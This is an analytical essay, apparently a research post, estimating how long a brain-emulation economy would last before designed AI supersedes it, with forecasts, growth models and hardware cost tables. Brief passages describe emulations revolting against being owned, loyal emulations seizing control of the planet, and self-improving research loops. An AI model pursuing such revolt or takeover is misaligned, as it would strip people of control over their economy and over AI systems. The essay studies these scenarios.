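Katja Grace had noticed that researchers who were asked directly when human-level AI would arrive tended to say in thirty or forty years, which is hard to reconcile with progress of 5 percent every twenty years. In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (2015), Grace suggested that Hanson's small sample might have come from slow subfields or from people who were hard to impress. Hanson instead distrusted the direct answers. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he noted that researchers put the date when most people lose their jobs much later than the date when computers can do almost everything, and said this showed they were not thinking consistently about the distant future. He thought people who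 had spent decades on hard problems had a better sense of the distance left. But in the 2016 survey, the median date was 2056 both when researchers were asked directly and when past progress was extrapolated, although other ways of asking gave less consistent answers.

Critics have also objected to extending the trend in a straight line. Over the twenty years Hanson's respondents looked back on, the price of computing fell by a factor of several hundred. Three more centuries "at past rates" would require fifteen more falls of that size, far beyond what physics allows for conventional computers. Either hardware would stop improving long before the three centuries were up, or each further increase in computing does more than the last, and the final 90 percent of the distance takes much less than nine times as long as the first 10 percent. The record since 2012 fits the second possibility better.

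### The distance left in 2026

Fourteen years have passed since Hanson first asked his question, slightly less than the time he estimates the economy takes to double. If AI had kept to the pace his respondents described, it would have covered another 3.5 to 7 percent of the distance to human level.

It has covered far more than that. The most impressive demonstration Hanson saw at the 2012 conference was a program that wrote one-sentence descriptions of short videos. Human judges found 27 percent of its sentences true, and 8 percent relevant and important enough to count as describing a salient event. Describing videos is now a routine, minor ability of general-purpose models. Korzekwa and co-authors (2024) asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every possible task, and the combined answers gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047. The 50 percent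 date was 13 years earlier than in a similar previous survey.

Even forecasts like these have tended to predict slower progress than actually occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous eighteen months of progress. The general public and forecasters with strong records in geopolitics had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

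Forecasters still disagree widely. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Patel himself now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, who also covers many sceptics. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that the year's evidence has not settled the dispute. But the dispute is mostly about years or decades, whereas Dollar's answer about grasping, taken literally, put human-level performance some two thousand years away. Even Erdil, the more cautious of Patel's two guests, expects AI to be folding laundry with robots at roughly human speed next year.

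If emulations arrived today, a date of 2047 for designed AI would leave 21 years and give an era of about six weeks. Erdil's 2040 would give four weeks, and Kokotajlo's 2027 about two days. These figures may be too low, because *Y* measures the remaining distance at the current pace, and many short forecasts assume that the pace will increase. For example, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, base part of their forecast on how much AI already speeds up programmers at AI companies, and expect that speedup to keep growing. Someone who thinks designed AI is one year away because AI will do much of the work should set *Y* above one year. Even so, it is hard to get *Y* back to anything near 150. Every year of AI progress before emulations arrive also shortens the era further, and if *Y* reaches zero first, there is no era.

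### Hanson's later estimates

Hanson has changed his estimate much less than the forecasters have. In the 2019 interview he still put human-level AI at least a century away, and perhaps several. He agreed that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a jump, but no bigger than earlier ones in seventy years of computing. He also argued that a surprise was unlikely. If AI depended on one huge discovery with an average wait of two hundred years, it would have about a half-percent chance of arriving every year, including the next one. But he believes most technologies arrive through many small steps, and if AI does too, a field that is only halfway there will almost certainly not finish within five years. This argument is sound if we know roughly how far along the field is, and for that he relied on the judgment of experienced researchers.

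Later, when GPT-3 and DALL-E were in the news, Hanson gave a median date of about 2150 in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* His uncertainty was wide, but he was "pretty sure it won't be in the next thirty years" and offered to bet on it. He wrote that impressive demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950, and that one of them had persuaded him to leave graduate school for AI in 1983. He preferred to watch the share of world income going to AI, which was still tiny and rising very slowly. In another post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected the next great acceleration in growth "sometime in the next few centuries".

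His 2150 date for human-level AI was roughly 125 years away, so emulations arriving halfway would leave about four doublings instead of ten. At one doubling a month, the era would last about four months. In the same article, he expected an economy with human-level AI to double "every few months or even faster". At three months per doubling, the era would last about a year.

More recently he has worried that progress may stop. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that falling fertility will make the world's population peak in about thirty years, and that innovation will then stop for centuries unless machines cheap enough to replace the missing workers arrive first. His interview on the podcast Cognitive Revolution covered both that pause and the prospect of full human-level AI within 60 to 90 years. A pause would delay designed AI by centuries without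 adding any doublings to the distance. An emulation era that began after such a pause could therefore be as short as one that began before it.

### Whether AI keeps pace with the economy

Hanson's method works only if each doubling of the economy brings AI about as much closer to human level as the last one did, whether AI is a fast sector or a slow one. In support, he suggests in a later post on Overcoming Bias that broadly capable AI will emerge as the world economy slowly collects many specific tools, with no single team inventing it. If AI is built from thousands of contributions from everywhere, it should advance at about the same speed as the rest of the economy.

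The exchange rate has not held since 2012, a period that is a fair test of it. The economy grew at an ordinary pace while AI advanced much further than it had during the previous doubling. AI can therefore progress much faster than the economy when people put a lot of money and computing into it, and the owners of an emulation economy would have strong reasons to do that. The record since 2012 doesn't show what would happen in an emulation economy, where the other sectors would also be changing quickly.

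Hanson's adjustment for copying has a related weakness. He treats growth from making more emulations as bringing designed AI no closer. But more emulations require more computers. If AI progress depends partly on how much computing researchers can use, some of this growth helps designed AI too, and *G* should be nearer 1 than 2.

Emulated researchers would also speed up more than their economy would. Today an AI researcher does 15 years of thinking in the time the economy takes to double. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would do about 83 subjective years of thinking during a one-month doubling, more than five times as much. If AI progress depended only on researchers' thinking time, and there were as many researchers as now, 150 years of progress would take 55 days instead of ten months.

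Hanson would answer that other fields also get fast researchers, that most useful innovation comes from outside formal research, and that extra research brings diminishing returns. The first reply is weaker than it looks, because monthly doubling depends partly on how quickly factories can reproduce themselves, whereas AI research is mostly software and could advance faster than the factories do. AI researchers would still have to wait for their computers. If training a large model takes two months on the available hardware, a researcher running at 1,000 times human speed waits 167 subjective years for the result.

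## Hours to weeks: emulated researchers build designed AI quickly

The argument made by the readers Hanson was answering goes back at least to November 2008, when he published the post "Emulations Go Foom". ("Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself explosively.) He imagined dozens of groups each spending up to a billion dollars on a small chance of building the first emulation. The winner would be at most about a year ahead and would then look for cheaper ways to run its emulation. Hanson expected it to cut costs by several orders of magnitude quite easily before further savings became hard to find. Once an emulation cost much less than people in some profession, a project would start selling copies. Regulators and customers might take months or years to accept them.

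In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Carl Shulman (2008) replied the same day that the winner could do better by copying its own engineers than by selling, once an emulation costs less to run than an engineer costs to hire. The copies already know the work and can run fast to learn whatever they lack. Whenever they find a way to run on less computing power, the same computers can run more of them. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints both posts with the comments, in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky mostly sided with Shulman.

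### A workforce that makes itself cheaper

Shulman's model has three quantities. The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on improving emulation design. The hardware, *h*, is the amount of computing the project has, which he treats as fixed in the short run. The efficiency, *e*, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on *s*. Knowledge therefore grows at the rate

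d*s*/d*t* = *h* · *e*(*s*).

Shulman didn't say what *e*(*s*) looks like, and one of his readers asked for equations. A simple choice is *e* = *c* · *s*^*a*, where *c* is a constant and *a* measures how much research pays off: 1 percent more accumulated research makes emulations about *a* percent more efficient. If the project starts with knowledge *s*₀, there are three cases:

- If *a* is below 1, *s* = [*s*₀^(1−*a*) + (1−*a*)*hct*]^(1/(1−*a*)). Knowledge keeps growing, but each doubling takes 2^(1−*a*) times as long as the one before.
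- If *a* = 1, *s* = *s*₀ · exp(*hct*), and knowledge doubles steadily every 0.69/(*hc*) years.
- If *a* is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and *s* becomes infinite at *t* = *s*₀^(1−*a*)/((*a*−1)*hc*).

Real emulations can't become infinitely efficient, so in the last case the growth speeds up until it reaches some physical limit.

Suppose a thousand people worked for ten years to produce the first cheap emulation, so *s*₀ is 10,000 researcher-years. Suppose also that the project then gets enough hardware to run ten million copies at human speed. Shulman thought a government could provide enough hardware for "many millions" of copies.

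| Value of *a* | Time to 10 times the efficiency | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 7 days | 10 weeks | 2 years |
| 1 | 20 hours | 40 hours | 2.5 days |
| 1.5 | 9 hours | 14 hours | 16 hours |

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* analyses a similar loop for today's AI and concludes that *a* is probably above 1, though today's AI is a different kind of software.

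The shortest times in the table are implausible as they stand, because ten million engineers couldn't repeat in nine hours what a thousand did in ten years. But the same hardware could instead run 10,000 copies at 1,000 times human speed, giving each a subjective year in those nine hours, which is more plausible.

In Shulman's equation, *h* only multiplies the right-hand side, whatever the shape of *e*(*s*), so ten times the hardware makes the same events happen ten times sooner. Each doubling still takes 1.4 times as long as the last when *a* = 0.5, and knowledge still doubles steadily when *a* = 1, but every 36 minutes instead of every six hours. The equation therefore doesn't support Shulman's claim that steady doubling needs a different efficiency function for each value of *h*, and that ten times more hardware would then cause an immediate explosion. His claim is true only if "steady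 doubling" means doubling at one particular rate, such as once a month, because then *c* has to be smaller when *h* is larger.

Extra hardware can still decide the outcome if rivals advance on their own schedule. With *a* = 0.5, a thousandfold gain takes two years, and Hanson's competitors would have caught up by then. Ten times the hardware cuts this to ten weeks. The project could also spend its earnings on more computers. If *h* grows in proportion to *s*^*b*, the exponents add, and *a* + *b* can exceed 1 even when *a* doesn't. Growth through buying hardware would be slower, since somebody has to manufacture more computers once the project has bought the existing ones.

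I'd expect a lot to depend on why emulations became cheap in the first place.

Shulman assumed that a few thousand humans would still be making good progress on the software at that point, because that progress would have brought the cost down. But if the cost fell mainly because computers got cheaper, or if the project had already found Hanson's easy savings, the copies would start with a low *a* and the loop would soon slow down.

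The hardware would also be expensive. If an emulation costs $100,000 a year to run, ten million would cost $1 trillion a year. Shulman suggested that a project without government backing could sell music, games and books made by fast emulations, or secretly ask a few dozen billionaires and chief executives for time on their servers. Those methods might pay for thousands of copies, but hardly for millions. His main scenario, in which a government takes over the project and gives it a large share of the country's data centres, is more realistic.

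Hanson objected that a company using an emulation for research gives up the rent it could have charged someone else, so making emulations cheaply doesn't by itself make research cheap. Shulman answered that renting them out would risk leaking the design, and that a company with sole knowledge of the design would earn far more from each dollar of research than its rivals could. The economist James Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow the money to catch up. This dispute affects who wins much more than how long the era lasts. If Hanson is right and emulations go to whoever pays most, many laboratories can hire emulated researchers, and one of those laboratories may still build designed AI quickly.

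### From cheaper emulations to designed AI

Shulman's loop only makes emulations cheaper, which on its own would strengthen their position in the labour market. The era ends only if the copies build something better than themselves. In a comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky reproduce, Shulman asked Hanson to imagine researchers who could study for a hundred years in eight hours, then split into a million copies running at 1,000 times human speed. He asked whether Hanson, given his experience in AI, really believed that they couldn't write a superhuman AI within a month. Hanson replied to the critics that he had assumed in his post that there were emulations but no other forms of machine intelligence, and he left those for another time.

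In that month each copy would have 83 subjective years, and together the copies would do 83 million researcher-years of work. They would need as much hardware as a billion emulations at human speed, about a hundred times more than the ten million in the table. With hardware for only ten million, the same work would take eight years. Finishing the work in a month would therefore first require a hundredfold improvement from the efficiency loop, which takes between 14 hours and ten weeks. Adding the month of AI research gives an era of roughly one to three and a half months, if 83 million researcher-years are enough to build designed AI.

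Shulman was writing about hand-coded AI, which might take little besides thought to build. Today's leading AI comes from training runs that use enormous amounts of computing power. Emulated researchers would have to share hardware with those runs, so a project couldn't use all of its hardware to run researchers, contrary to the model's assumption.

If Shulman's researchers succeed within weeks, emulations could arrive before designed AI and still never do most of the world's work, so their era might not even begin by Hanson's definition. Emulations would probably become cheaper than highly paid specialists, and so worth copying as engineers, before they became cheaper than most workers. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that Hanson's scenario also needs the economy to more or less settle down before anyone builds designed AI,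 even with emulations helping to build it.

### Learning from a working brain

Emulated researchers could also study themselves. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) thinks working emulations could greatly improve our understanding of cognition, which could lead to a method that people can extend to get beyond human intelligence. He notes that emulation itself isn't obviously such a method, because past a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent.

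With a working emulation, researchers could record any cell, change a connection and rerun the same moment to see the effect. Scott Alexander, on Slate Star Codex, adds that they could make thousands of copies of one subject for randomised trials and restore any that died from a backup. This weakens Hanson's comparison with programmers who learn little from reading tangled code, because these researchers could also run experiments on the emulation.

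Emulated researchers might still learn slowly. As Eth explains, brain emulation requires detailed knowledge of the brain's parts, while brain-inspired AI requires more understanding of how they work together. A project could succeed at emulation without much of that understanding. Researchers would also have already learned some of the easier lessons from partial brain models built on the way to the first emulation.

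Success would end the emulation era, because brain-inspired AI isn't a copy of anyone and its designers could leave out whatever made emulations expensive or limited. The timing is much less clear. Chalmers says only that greater-than-human AI would follow human-level AI "within decades", a deliberately conservative figure. His argument is a good reason to expect the era to end, but doesn't show that this would happen in weeks. Eth also suggests that emulations might choose to skip brain-inspired AI because it would be dangerous. If they think fast enough, waiting for a safer design would add little calendar time.

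### Altering the emulations

Another possibility is to improve the emulations directly. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make emulations a thousand times more efficient without understanding them well enough to write an AI from scratch. He argued that any technology that could do it without driving them insane could also upgrade them. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than necessary, and that most of the efficiency gains would come from removing the excess. That is a good answer for the early gains, because an engineer can discover by trial and error that a simpler model of a synapse works just as well, without learning anything about how to make a person cleverer.

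Selection doesn't require much understanding either. A project could make many copies of an emulation, change each one slightly at random, keep those that did best on difficult tasks, and repeat. Most changes would do harm, and it takes time to find out whether a mind has become slightly better at hard problems. If each round needs a subjective year of training and testing, a hundred rounds would take a century at human speed, or about five weeks at 1,000 times human speed, though nobody knows how much they would achieve.

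According to Peter McCluskey's review of Hanson's book, Hanson allows for moderate improvements, at most a doubling of IQ, before returns diminish. McCluskey thinks few sceptics will be convinced that such improvements would make little difference to the scenario. He adds that someone might turn emulated bonobos into superhuman minds if brains are just slightly easier to tweak than Hanson assumes.

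At first, alterations like these would change the emulations without ending their era. Alexander expects employers to suppress emulations' sex drives "about ten minutes" into the era, but an emulation altered in this way, or given a better memory, is still recognisably a version of a particular person. Enough changes would end the era, even if every worker still descended from a brain scan. Eth doubts that emulations could be improved nearly as fast as designed AI could improve itself, because the brain's messy structure would slow the work. Altered emulations may therefore matter most as better researchers, who shorten the time until designed AI replaces them.

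Yudkowsky also thought it unrealistic that emulations who were smarter, faster and more numerous than biological humans would accept being traded as property for more than a week. A revolt would change who controlled the economy, but emulations would still do the work. In one of Shulman's scenarios, a government's loyal emulations take control of the planet. Such a group could build designed AI at once, or it could ban it and make the era very long.

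### Three centuries in a tenth of a second

Hanson's later defence of a long era takes on a much more extreme calculation. Suppose a million emulations, each as good as a hundred average AI researchers, run at a million times human speed. If AI has so far had about a thousand average researchers at a time, research effort rises by a factor of

(10⁶ × 10² × 10⁶) / 10³ = 10¹¹.

At a hundred billion times the old pace, three centuries of progress take about a tenth of a second.

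Each researcher would experience that tenth of a second as 26 hours. The calculation therefore depends on a million people finishing three centuries of science in about a day of experienced time, with almost no time to read each other's results. At that speed, colleagues would have to be within about 15 metres of each other to talk without a noticeable lag.

Hanson makes four objections. A million emulations at a million times human speed cost at least as much as a trillion at human speed, so the economy would have to grow a lot before anyone could afford them. Fast researchers would speed up most other fields as well. The best researchers look a hundred times better than average only in hindsight, and young copies of them assigned to new topics wouldn't do nearly as well. Finally, most useful innovation comes from outside formal research, and where economists have measured the effect of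 adding researchers, progress seems to grow more like the square root of their number.

The point about other fields doesn't lengthen the era in calendar time, since the economy would go through the same doublings faster. The point about quality removes at most a factor of a hundred.

Diminishing returns make a much bigger difference, but the era would still be very short. The square root of 10¹¹ is about 316,000, and at that multiple of the old pace, three centuries of progress take a little over eight hours. Hanson's own square-root law gives almost the same answer as his critics get, if the workforce is as large as they assume. If the quality bonus is also removed, the same progress takes three and a half days.

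| Research effort compared with the past | Three centuries of progress, if proportional to effort | If proportional to the square root of effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 times | 16 weeks | 9.5 years |
| 1 million times | 2.6 hours | 16 weeks |
| 1 billion times | 9 seconds | 3.5 days |
| 100 billion times | 0.1 seconds | 8 hours |

His case therefore depends mostly on cost. At 1,000 times the old research effort, the square-root law gives more than nine years. Even that estimate assumes the law holds, and Alexander found that the study Hanson's book cites for diminishing returns is about government spending on agricultural research.

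The cost objection rules out the original calculation. Suppose emulations start by doing the work of four billion people, their number doubles every month, and 1 percent of them work on AI. It would take almost 15 months to reach a trillion emulated AI researchers running at human speed, which is longer than the ten months Hanson gives the whole era.

But the researchers wouldn't need to wait for that. One percent of four billion is 40 million, or 40,000 times the original thousand. By the square-root law, they would make progress 200 times faster and cover Hanson's remaining 150 years in nine months. If their number doubled every month, they would need only about four months.

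The era gets shorter if less work remains, but not in proportion, because today's faster progress already comes from many more than a thousand researchers. Suppose designed AI is five years away at the current pace and the field employs 100,000 people. Forty million emulations would be 400 times as many, and they would need three months under the square-root law, or less than five days if progress is proportional to effort.

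## A long overlap: emulations keep earning alongside designed AI

Even if emulated researchers built designed AI within months, emulations could still have work. After *The Age of Em* came out, Hanson argued that emulations and designed AI would probably share the world's mental work for a long time, with the balance shifting gradually. On this view, it also matters less which arrives first, because he expects emulations to take back many jobs that computers have already taken.

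### Why Hanson expects emulations to keep working

Old technologies often stay in wide use long after new ones arrive. Cities are ten thousand years old, yet about half of humanity still lives outside them, and people still build with wood and wear wool. Sometimes new technologies almost entirely replace older ones, as asphalt has for road traffic and new versions of an operating system do for old versions. Hanson thinks the outcome depends on how large the new technology's average advantage is compared with how much that advantage varies between uses. Technologies that take over almost everywhere tend to come from one or a few key innovations.

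Mental work varies widely, and so does the software that might do it, which suggests that it would displace workers slowly. But human workers have a disadvantage in every job because biological hardware barely improves while computers keep getting better. Hanson accepts that this could quickly make humans uncompetitive in almost every job. Emulations would run on the same computers as designed AI, so they wouldn't have this disadvantage, and competition between the two would depend on their software.

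In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, Hanson explains why he thinks brains would do well in that contest. Brain tissue takes up space and energy, so evolution could rarely just add new code. Instead, it mostly reorganised existing code more compactly, which over a very long time produced a tangled but well-integrated system. Programmers have plenty of memory, so they can write new code from scratch and keep it separate from everything else. Their code is quick to produce, but it "rots", becoming more fragile with each adaptation until somebody rewrites it. Hanson concludes that emulations would do best at broad, stable jobs that affect many other jobs, such as senior management, and artificial code at narrow, fast-changing ones.

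He combined this with his view that AI will accumulate from many separate tools, rather than from one team suddenly inventing a machine that can do everything. In the book, he expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30 percent of future situations if his main assumptions held, and in at least 5 percent overall. He now raised the overall figure to 80 percent and offered his bet on emulations' share of world income at even odds. To win, he would also need the book to be a useful guide to the period when emulations earned that share.

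The 80 percent figure is hard to justify. The persistence argument makes it less likely that designed AI would quickly displace emulations, but it gives no new reason to think that anyone will build emulations or make them cheap. The bet doesn't test whether that will happen either, because its period begins only once emulations are as cheap as human workers, and nobody has to pay if they never are.

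Hanson measures the "long" future of brain code in economic doublings rather than years, so if the economy doubles every month, an overlap of twenty doublings lasts twenty months.

### What it would cost to run an emulation

Hanson's argument depends on emulations being cheap, and on present hardware they would be very expensive. Nobody knows the exact cost, because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues cite estimates from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second for a human brain, and work through two scenarios near the bottom of that range. In the more detailed one, each neuron has five compartments with their own electrical behaviour, and synapses briefly weaken or strengthen after use.

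The model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. Each neuron then takes about 3.45 million operations per second and each synapse about 80,000. With 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the total is

(8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.45 × 10⁶) + (1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10⁴) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations of this kind per second, so the arithmetic alone would take 209,000 chips. Moving the data would take about nine million, because the chips would have to read 16 bytes for each synapse 10,000 times a second.

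Almost all of that effort would be wasted. A typical neuron fires only about once a second, so at almost every step nothing happens at a given synapse. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, using about 100 operations per update. That cuts the work on synapses 800-fold, but the total only about 44-fold, because the neurons still need constant updating. About 5,000 chips could then do the arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect this approach to save a few orders of magnitude, but warn that the savings shrink in dense, active networks.

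The chips still have to store the state of every synapse, including inactive ones. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and rents for about $2 an hour.

| What the chips store | Memory (petabytes) | H100 chips | Cost per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 bytes per synapse, with no lasting learning | 2.7 | 34,000 | $68,000 |
| 32 bytes per synapse, with lasting learning | 5.4 | 68,000 | $136,000 |
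| The same with less precise numbers | 3.5 | 44,000 | $88,000 |
| Also dropping a little over half of the synapses | 1.6 | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Dropping about three quarters of the synapses | 0.8 | 10,000 | $20,000 |

A realistic range is therefore about 10,000 to 40,000 chips per emulation, with a middle figure of 20,000 chips and $40,000 an hour. The second row matters because the emulation that Zanichelli and colleagues costed can't form new memories, so it wouldn't be much use as a worker. The last two rows hold only if most synapses are weak enough to remove. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a detailed model of a brain.

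In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons also estimates 20,000 chips, though for a human brain made of the simplest possible neurons, and he expects those chips to spend most of their time moving data. An emulation could need even more hardware. Renaud Jolivet, who spoke at Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop*, thinks emulation researchers have neglected glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and that nobody has good models of what they compute. Michael Andregg was more optimistic at the same workshop. He thought the computing may be easier than people assume if a model of the brain's circuits is enough, and he expected requirements to fall over five to ten years.

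At $40,000 an hour, an emulation running at human speed would cost 200 times as much as a senior professional paid $200 an hour. By Hanson's definition, the era wouldn't have started, because hiring people would be far cheaper than running emulations of them.

There also wouldn't be enough chips. AI 2027 forecast that the world would have computing power equal to about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. All of it together would run 2,000 emulations at human speed. To match a workforce of four billion people, the supply would have to grow two-million-fold, or about 21 doublings. Even if it doubled every month along with the economy, that would take 21 months, about as long as Hanson's whole era.

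### One to five times human speed

Each simulation step covers 100 microseconds of brain activity, so an emulation running at *N* times human speed has 100/*N* microseconds to compute it. With 20,000 chips, each chip simulates 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, each step must finish in 20 microseconds, which leaves about nine for sending signals between chips. At ten times human speed, each step must finish in 10 microseconds, which is less time than the neuron updates alone require.

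Using more chips would reduce the time spent on arithmetic, but it would cost more and require more communication between chips. Real neurons take roughly a millisecond to signal each other, so the chips wouldn't need to exchange messages at every step. But at 1,000 times human speed, a millisecond of brain time lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross a network and return.

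The largest test so far was much slower. Schons describes how researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips in 2024, at 1/120 of real speed. The simulated neurons averaged only 600 synapses each, a tenth to a fifth of the realistic number.

One to five times human speed is far slower than the typical speed of 1,000 times that Hanson gives in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*. A two-year era would contain 2,000 subjective years at Hanson's speed, but only two to ten at the slower speeds. Bryan Caplan's objection in Econlib (2016) that emulations live through millennia in one human year would no longer apply, and biological humans could follow events almost as they happened. Hanson also expects emulations to have careers of about a subjective century. That takes twenty calendar years at five times human speed, so hardly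 any emulations would reach retirement in a two-year era. The era would have to last 200 years at that speed to contain the ten subjective centuries Hanson was defending.

Memory accounts for most of the cost, so running an emulation at five times human speed costs little more than running it at human speed. The same chips produce five hours of thought for $40,000, or $8,000 per hour of work, which is still 40 times the professional's pay. For the same reason, slowing down saves almost nothing, so Hanson's idea of retired emulations living cheaply at a tiny fraction of human speed would work only if they could move to slower, cheaper memory.

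These limits come from current chips, and special hardware could loosen them. Zanichelli and colleagues mention Hala Point, a brain-inspired machine with 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 such machines would have as many neurons as a human brain, but it would take more than 1,300 to match its synapses.

### How far compression could go

Joe Carlsmith's central estimate in 2020 was that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to do what a human brain does. The full model above needs about 14,000 times as much, and the event-driven version 320 times as much. Fifteen H100s could supply 10¹⁵ operations per second for $30 an hour. If emulations could run that cheaply, they would undercut most professionals, and Hanson's scenario would look much more realistic.

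However, Carlsmith estimated the computing needed to perform the brain's tasks, which a very different program might do. An emulation also has to preserve what makes the brain a particular person's. Fifteen H100s have 1.2 trillion bytes of memory, or about one bit for every 18 synapses. Storing even one byte per synapse would take more than 2,000 chips and cost over $4,000 an hour. To get near $30 an hour, engineers would have to discard most of the wiring diagram as well as simplify the arithmetic.

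They might do this by distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation. Imitating a few seconds of behaviour could be fairly cheap. Capturing how a person's memories and beliefs change over years would be much harder, because the training data might have to cover years too. Recording ten subjective years at five times human speed would take two calendar years, the full length of Hanson's era, and cost about $700 million.

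A distilled copy may also not count as an emulation, because it learns to match a person's behaviour without necessarily reproducing the brain processes that cause it. If distillation were the only way to make emulated workers affordable, the economy would rely on something closer to designed AI trained to resemble particular people.

### Competing on the same chips

Hardware will keep getting cheaper, but that will help designed AI as well as emulations. Cannell (2023), in *The Economic Parity Challenge*, argues that emulations make economic sense only if they cost no more in total than human-level designed AI. He divides the cost of emulations into scanning, imaging and running. He compares the cost of imaging with the cost of training an AI, because a developer pays for either once and can then make many copies.

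At the running costs above, the one-off expenses hardly matter. Suppose imaging a brain costs $4 billion. Running one emulation for a year costs $350 million, so running a dozen copies for a year would cost $4.2 billion, more than the imaging. Even if imaging were free, an emulation company could still lose to a competitor whose AI was cheaper to run.

Even if emulations and designed AI had equal access to hardware, as Hanson assumes, designed AI would get more performance from it. Current AI chips do most of their arithmetic in circuits built for multiplying large, dense grids of numbers. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second with these circuits, but an emulation's scattered, irregular calculations can't use them and run at about a tenth of that rate. The trend also favours designed AI. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing power has grown about threefold every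 two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory speed and 1.4-fold for connections between chips. Over ten years, that is a gain of about 240-fold in arithmetic, but only 10-fold in memory speed and 5-fold in connections, the two things emulations need most. Emulation engineers also have to copy an existing brain, so they can't redesign it to suit the chips as AI engineers can with their models.

A leading AI model might need 8 to 16 H100s per copy, so the chips for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of the model. If future models need 100 chips each, the same chips could still run 200 copies. The gap is much larger for some tasks. An AI can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulation that took three hours to write it at human speed would cost $120,000, more than a million times as much.

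We can use Hanson's own rule to test whether emulations could survive such a gap. Suppose the logarithm of designed AI's cost advantage follows a bell curve across jobs, and emulations keep the jobs where they are cheaper. The table shows the share of jobs they keep. "Typical variation" is one standard deviation, so fourfold means designed AI's advantage in many jobs is at least four times larger or smaller than average.

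| Average cost advantage of designed AI | Twofold typical variation | Fourfold | Sixteenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| 40 times | about 0 | 0.4% | 9% |
| 1,000 times | about 0 | about 0 | 0.6% |
| 1 million times | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

Hanson's conclusion follows easily when emulations and designed AI cost about the same. If emulations cost 1,000 times as much, they keep almost none of the work, even if jobs differ enormously. They might still do work that customers or the law reserve for a particular human mind, but that is probably too little to amount to an emulation era.

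The same model can produce the gradual decline that Hanson describes. If typical variation is sixteenfold and designed AI's average advantage doubles each time the economy does, the emulations' share falls from 90 to 10 percent over about ten doublings. In an economy that doubles monthly, even this gradual decline would take only about ten months.

### What the AI of 2026 does to the argument

Hanson's examples of persistence depend on designed AI arriving as many different tools. The leading AI of 2026 is much more uniform. A single model can write software, translate, draft contracts and answer customers' questions, often with only its instructions changed. Thousands of researchers contributed to it, but its abilities come from one general method of training large neural networks. By Hanson's criterion, this kind of AI should spread more like asphalt than like the many separate machines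 that replaced manual work over two centuries.

These networks also have several of the properties Hanson attributed to brains. They are densely connected and hard to split into useful parts, they tolerate some damage, and they don't separate memory from processing. When Hanson compared the two kinds of code, he said that only a few parts of artificial code came from statistical analysis of large datasets, and that no artificial code came close to the brain's generality, however much hardware or labour people put into it. Since then, code produced from large datasets has become the most general software. He also thought that matching brains at what they do best would take unrealistically large investments for a long time, but companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year trying to do it.

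His claim about rot has held up somewhat better. Companies replace their models with newly trained ones every few months, much as programmers rewrite old software. But a new model usually takes over its predecessor's jobs and does them better, so frequent replacement doesn't obviously create work for emulations.

His doubts about one team suddenly pulling far ahead have also held up so far, since several companies sell models of similar ability. AI has also been slow to replace human workers. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reports that only 15 percent of workers used AI daily as of May 2026, though some may not notice the AI inside their other software. Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, describes payroll data on two occupations highly exposed to AI, one of them customer service. In that data, employment fell first among young workers after ChatGPT appeared in November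 2022, while employment among older workers stayed stable or grew.

Other data are less clear. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites one analysis in which unemployment rose less in occupations more exposed to AI. In another, job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but the fall had started in 2022. These findings don't look like a sudden takeover of mental work. The delay may partly reflect how recently AI became good at these jobs, and people also have advantages that emulations would lack, such as bodies and existing contracts.

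Emulations would be more like the young workers. A copy of an experienced accountant would have the accountant's skills but would still need someone to hire it. Hanson himself expects the kind of code that has recently done a task to have an advantage in keeping it, especially when the same kind of code also does connected tasks. If emulations arrive after designed AI has taken over most office work, designed AI will have that advantage.

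## No emulation era: designed AI arrives first

According to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, researchers tend to expect designed AI to arrive before brain emulations. If they are right, there will be no emulation era. The reliability of this conclusion depends on how far apart the two would arrive, and on whether human-level AI could close the gap by building emulations itself.

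### Worms, flies and mice

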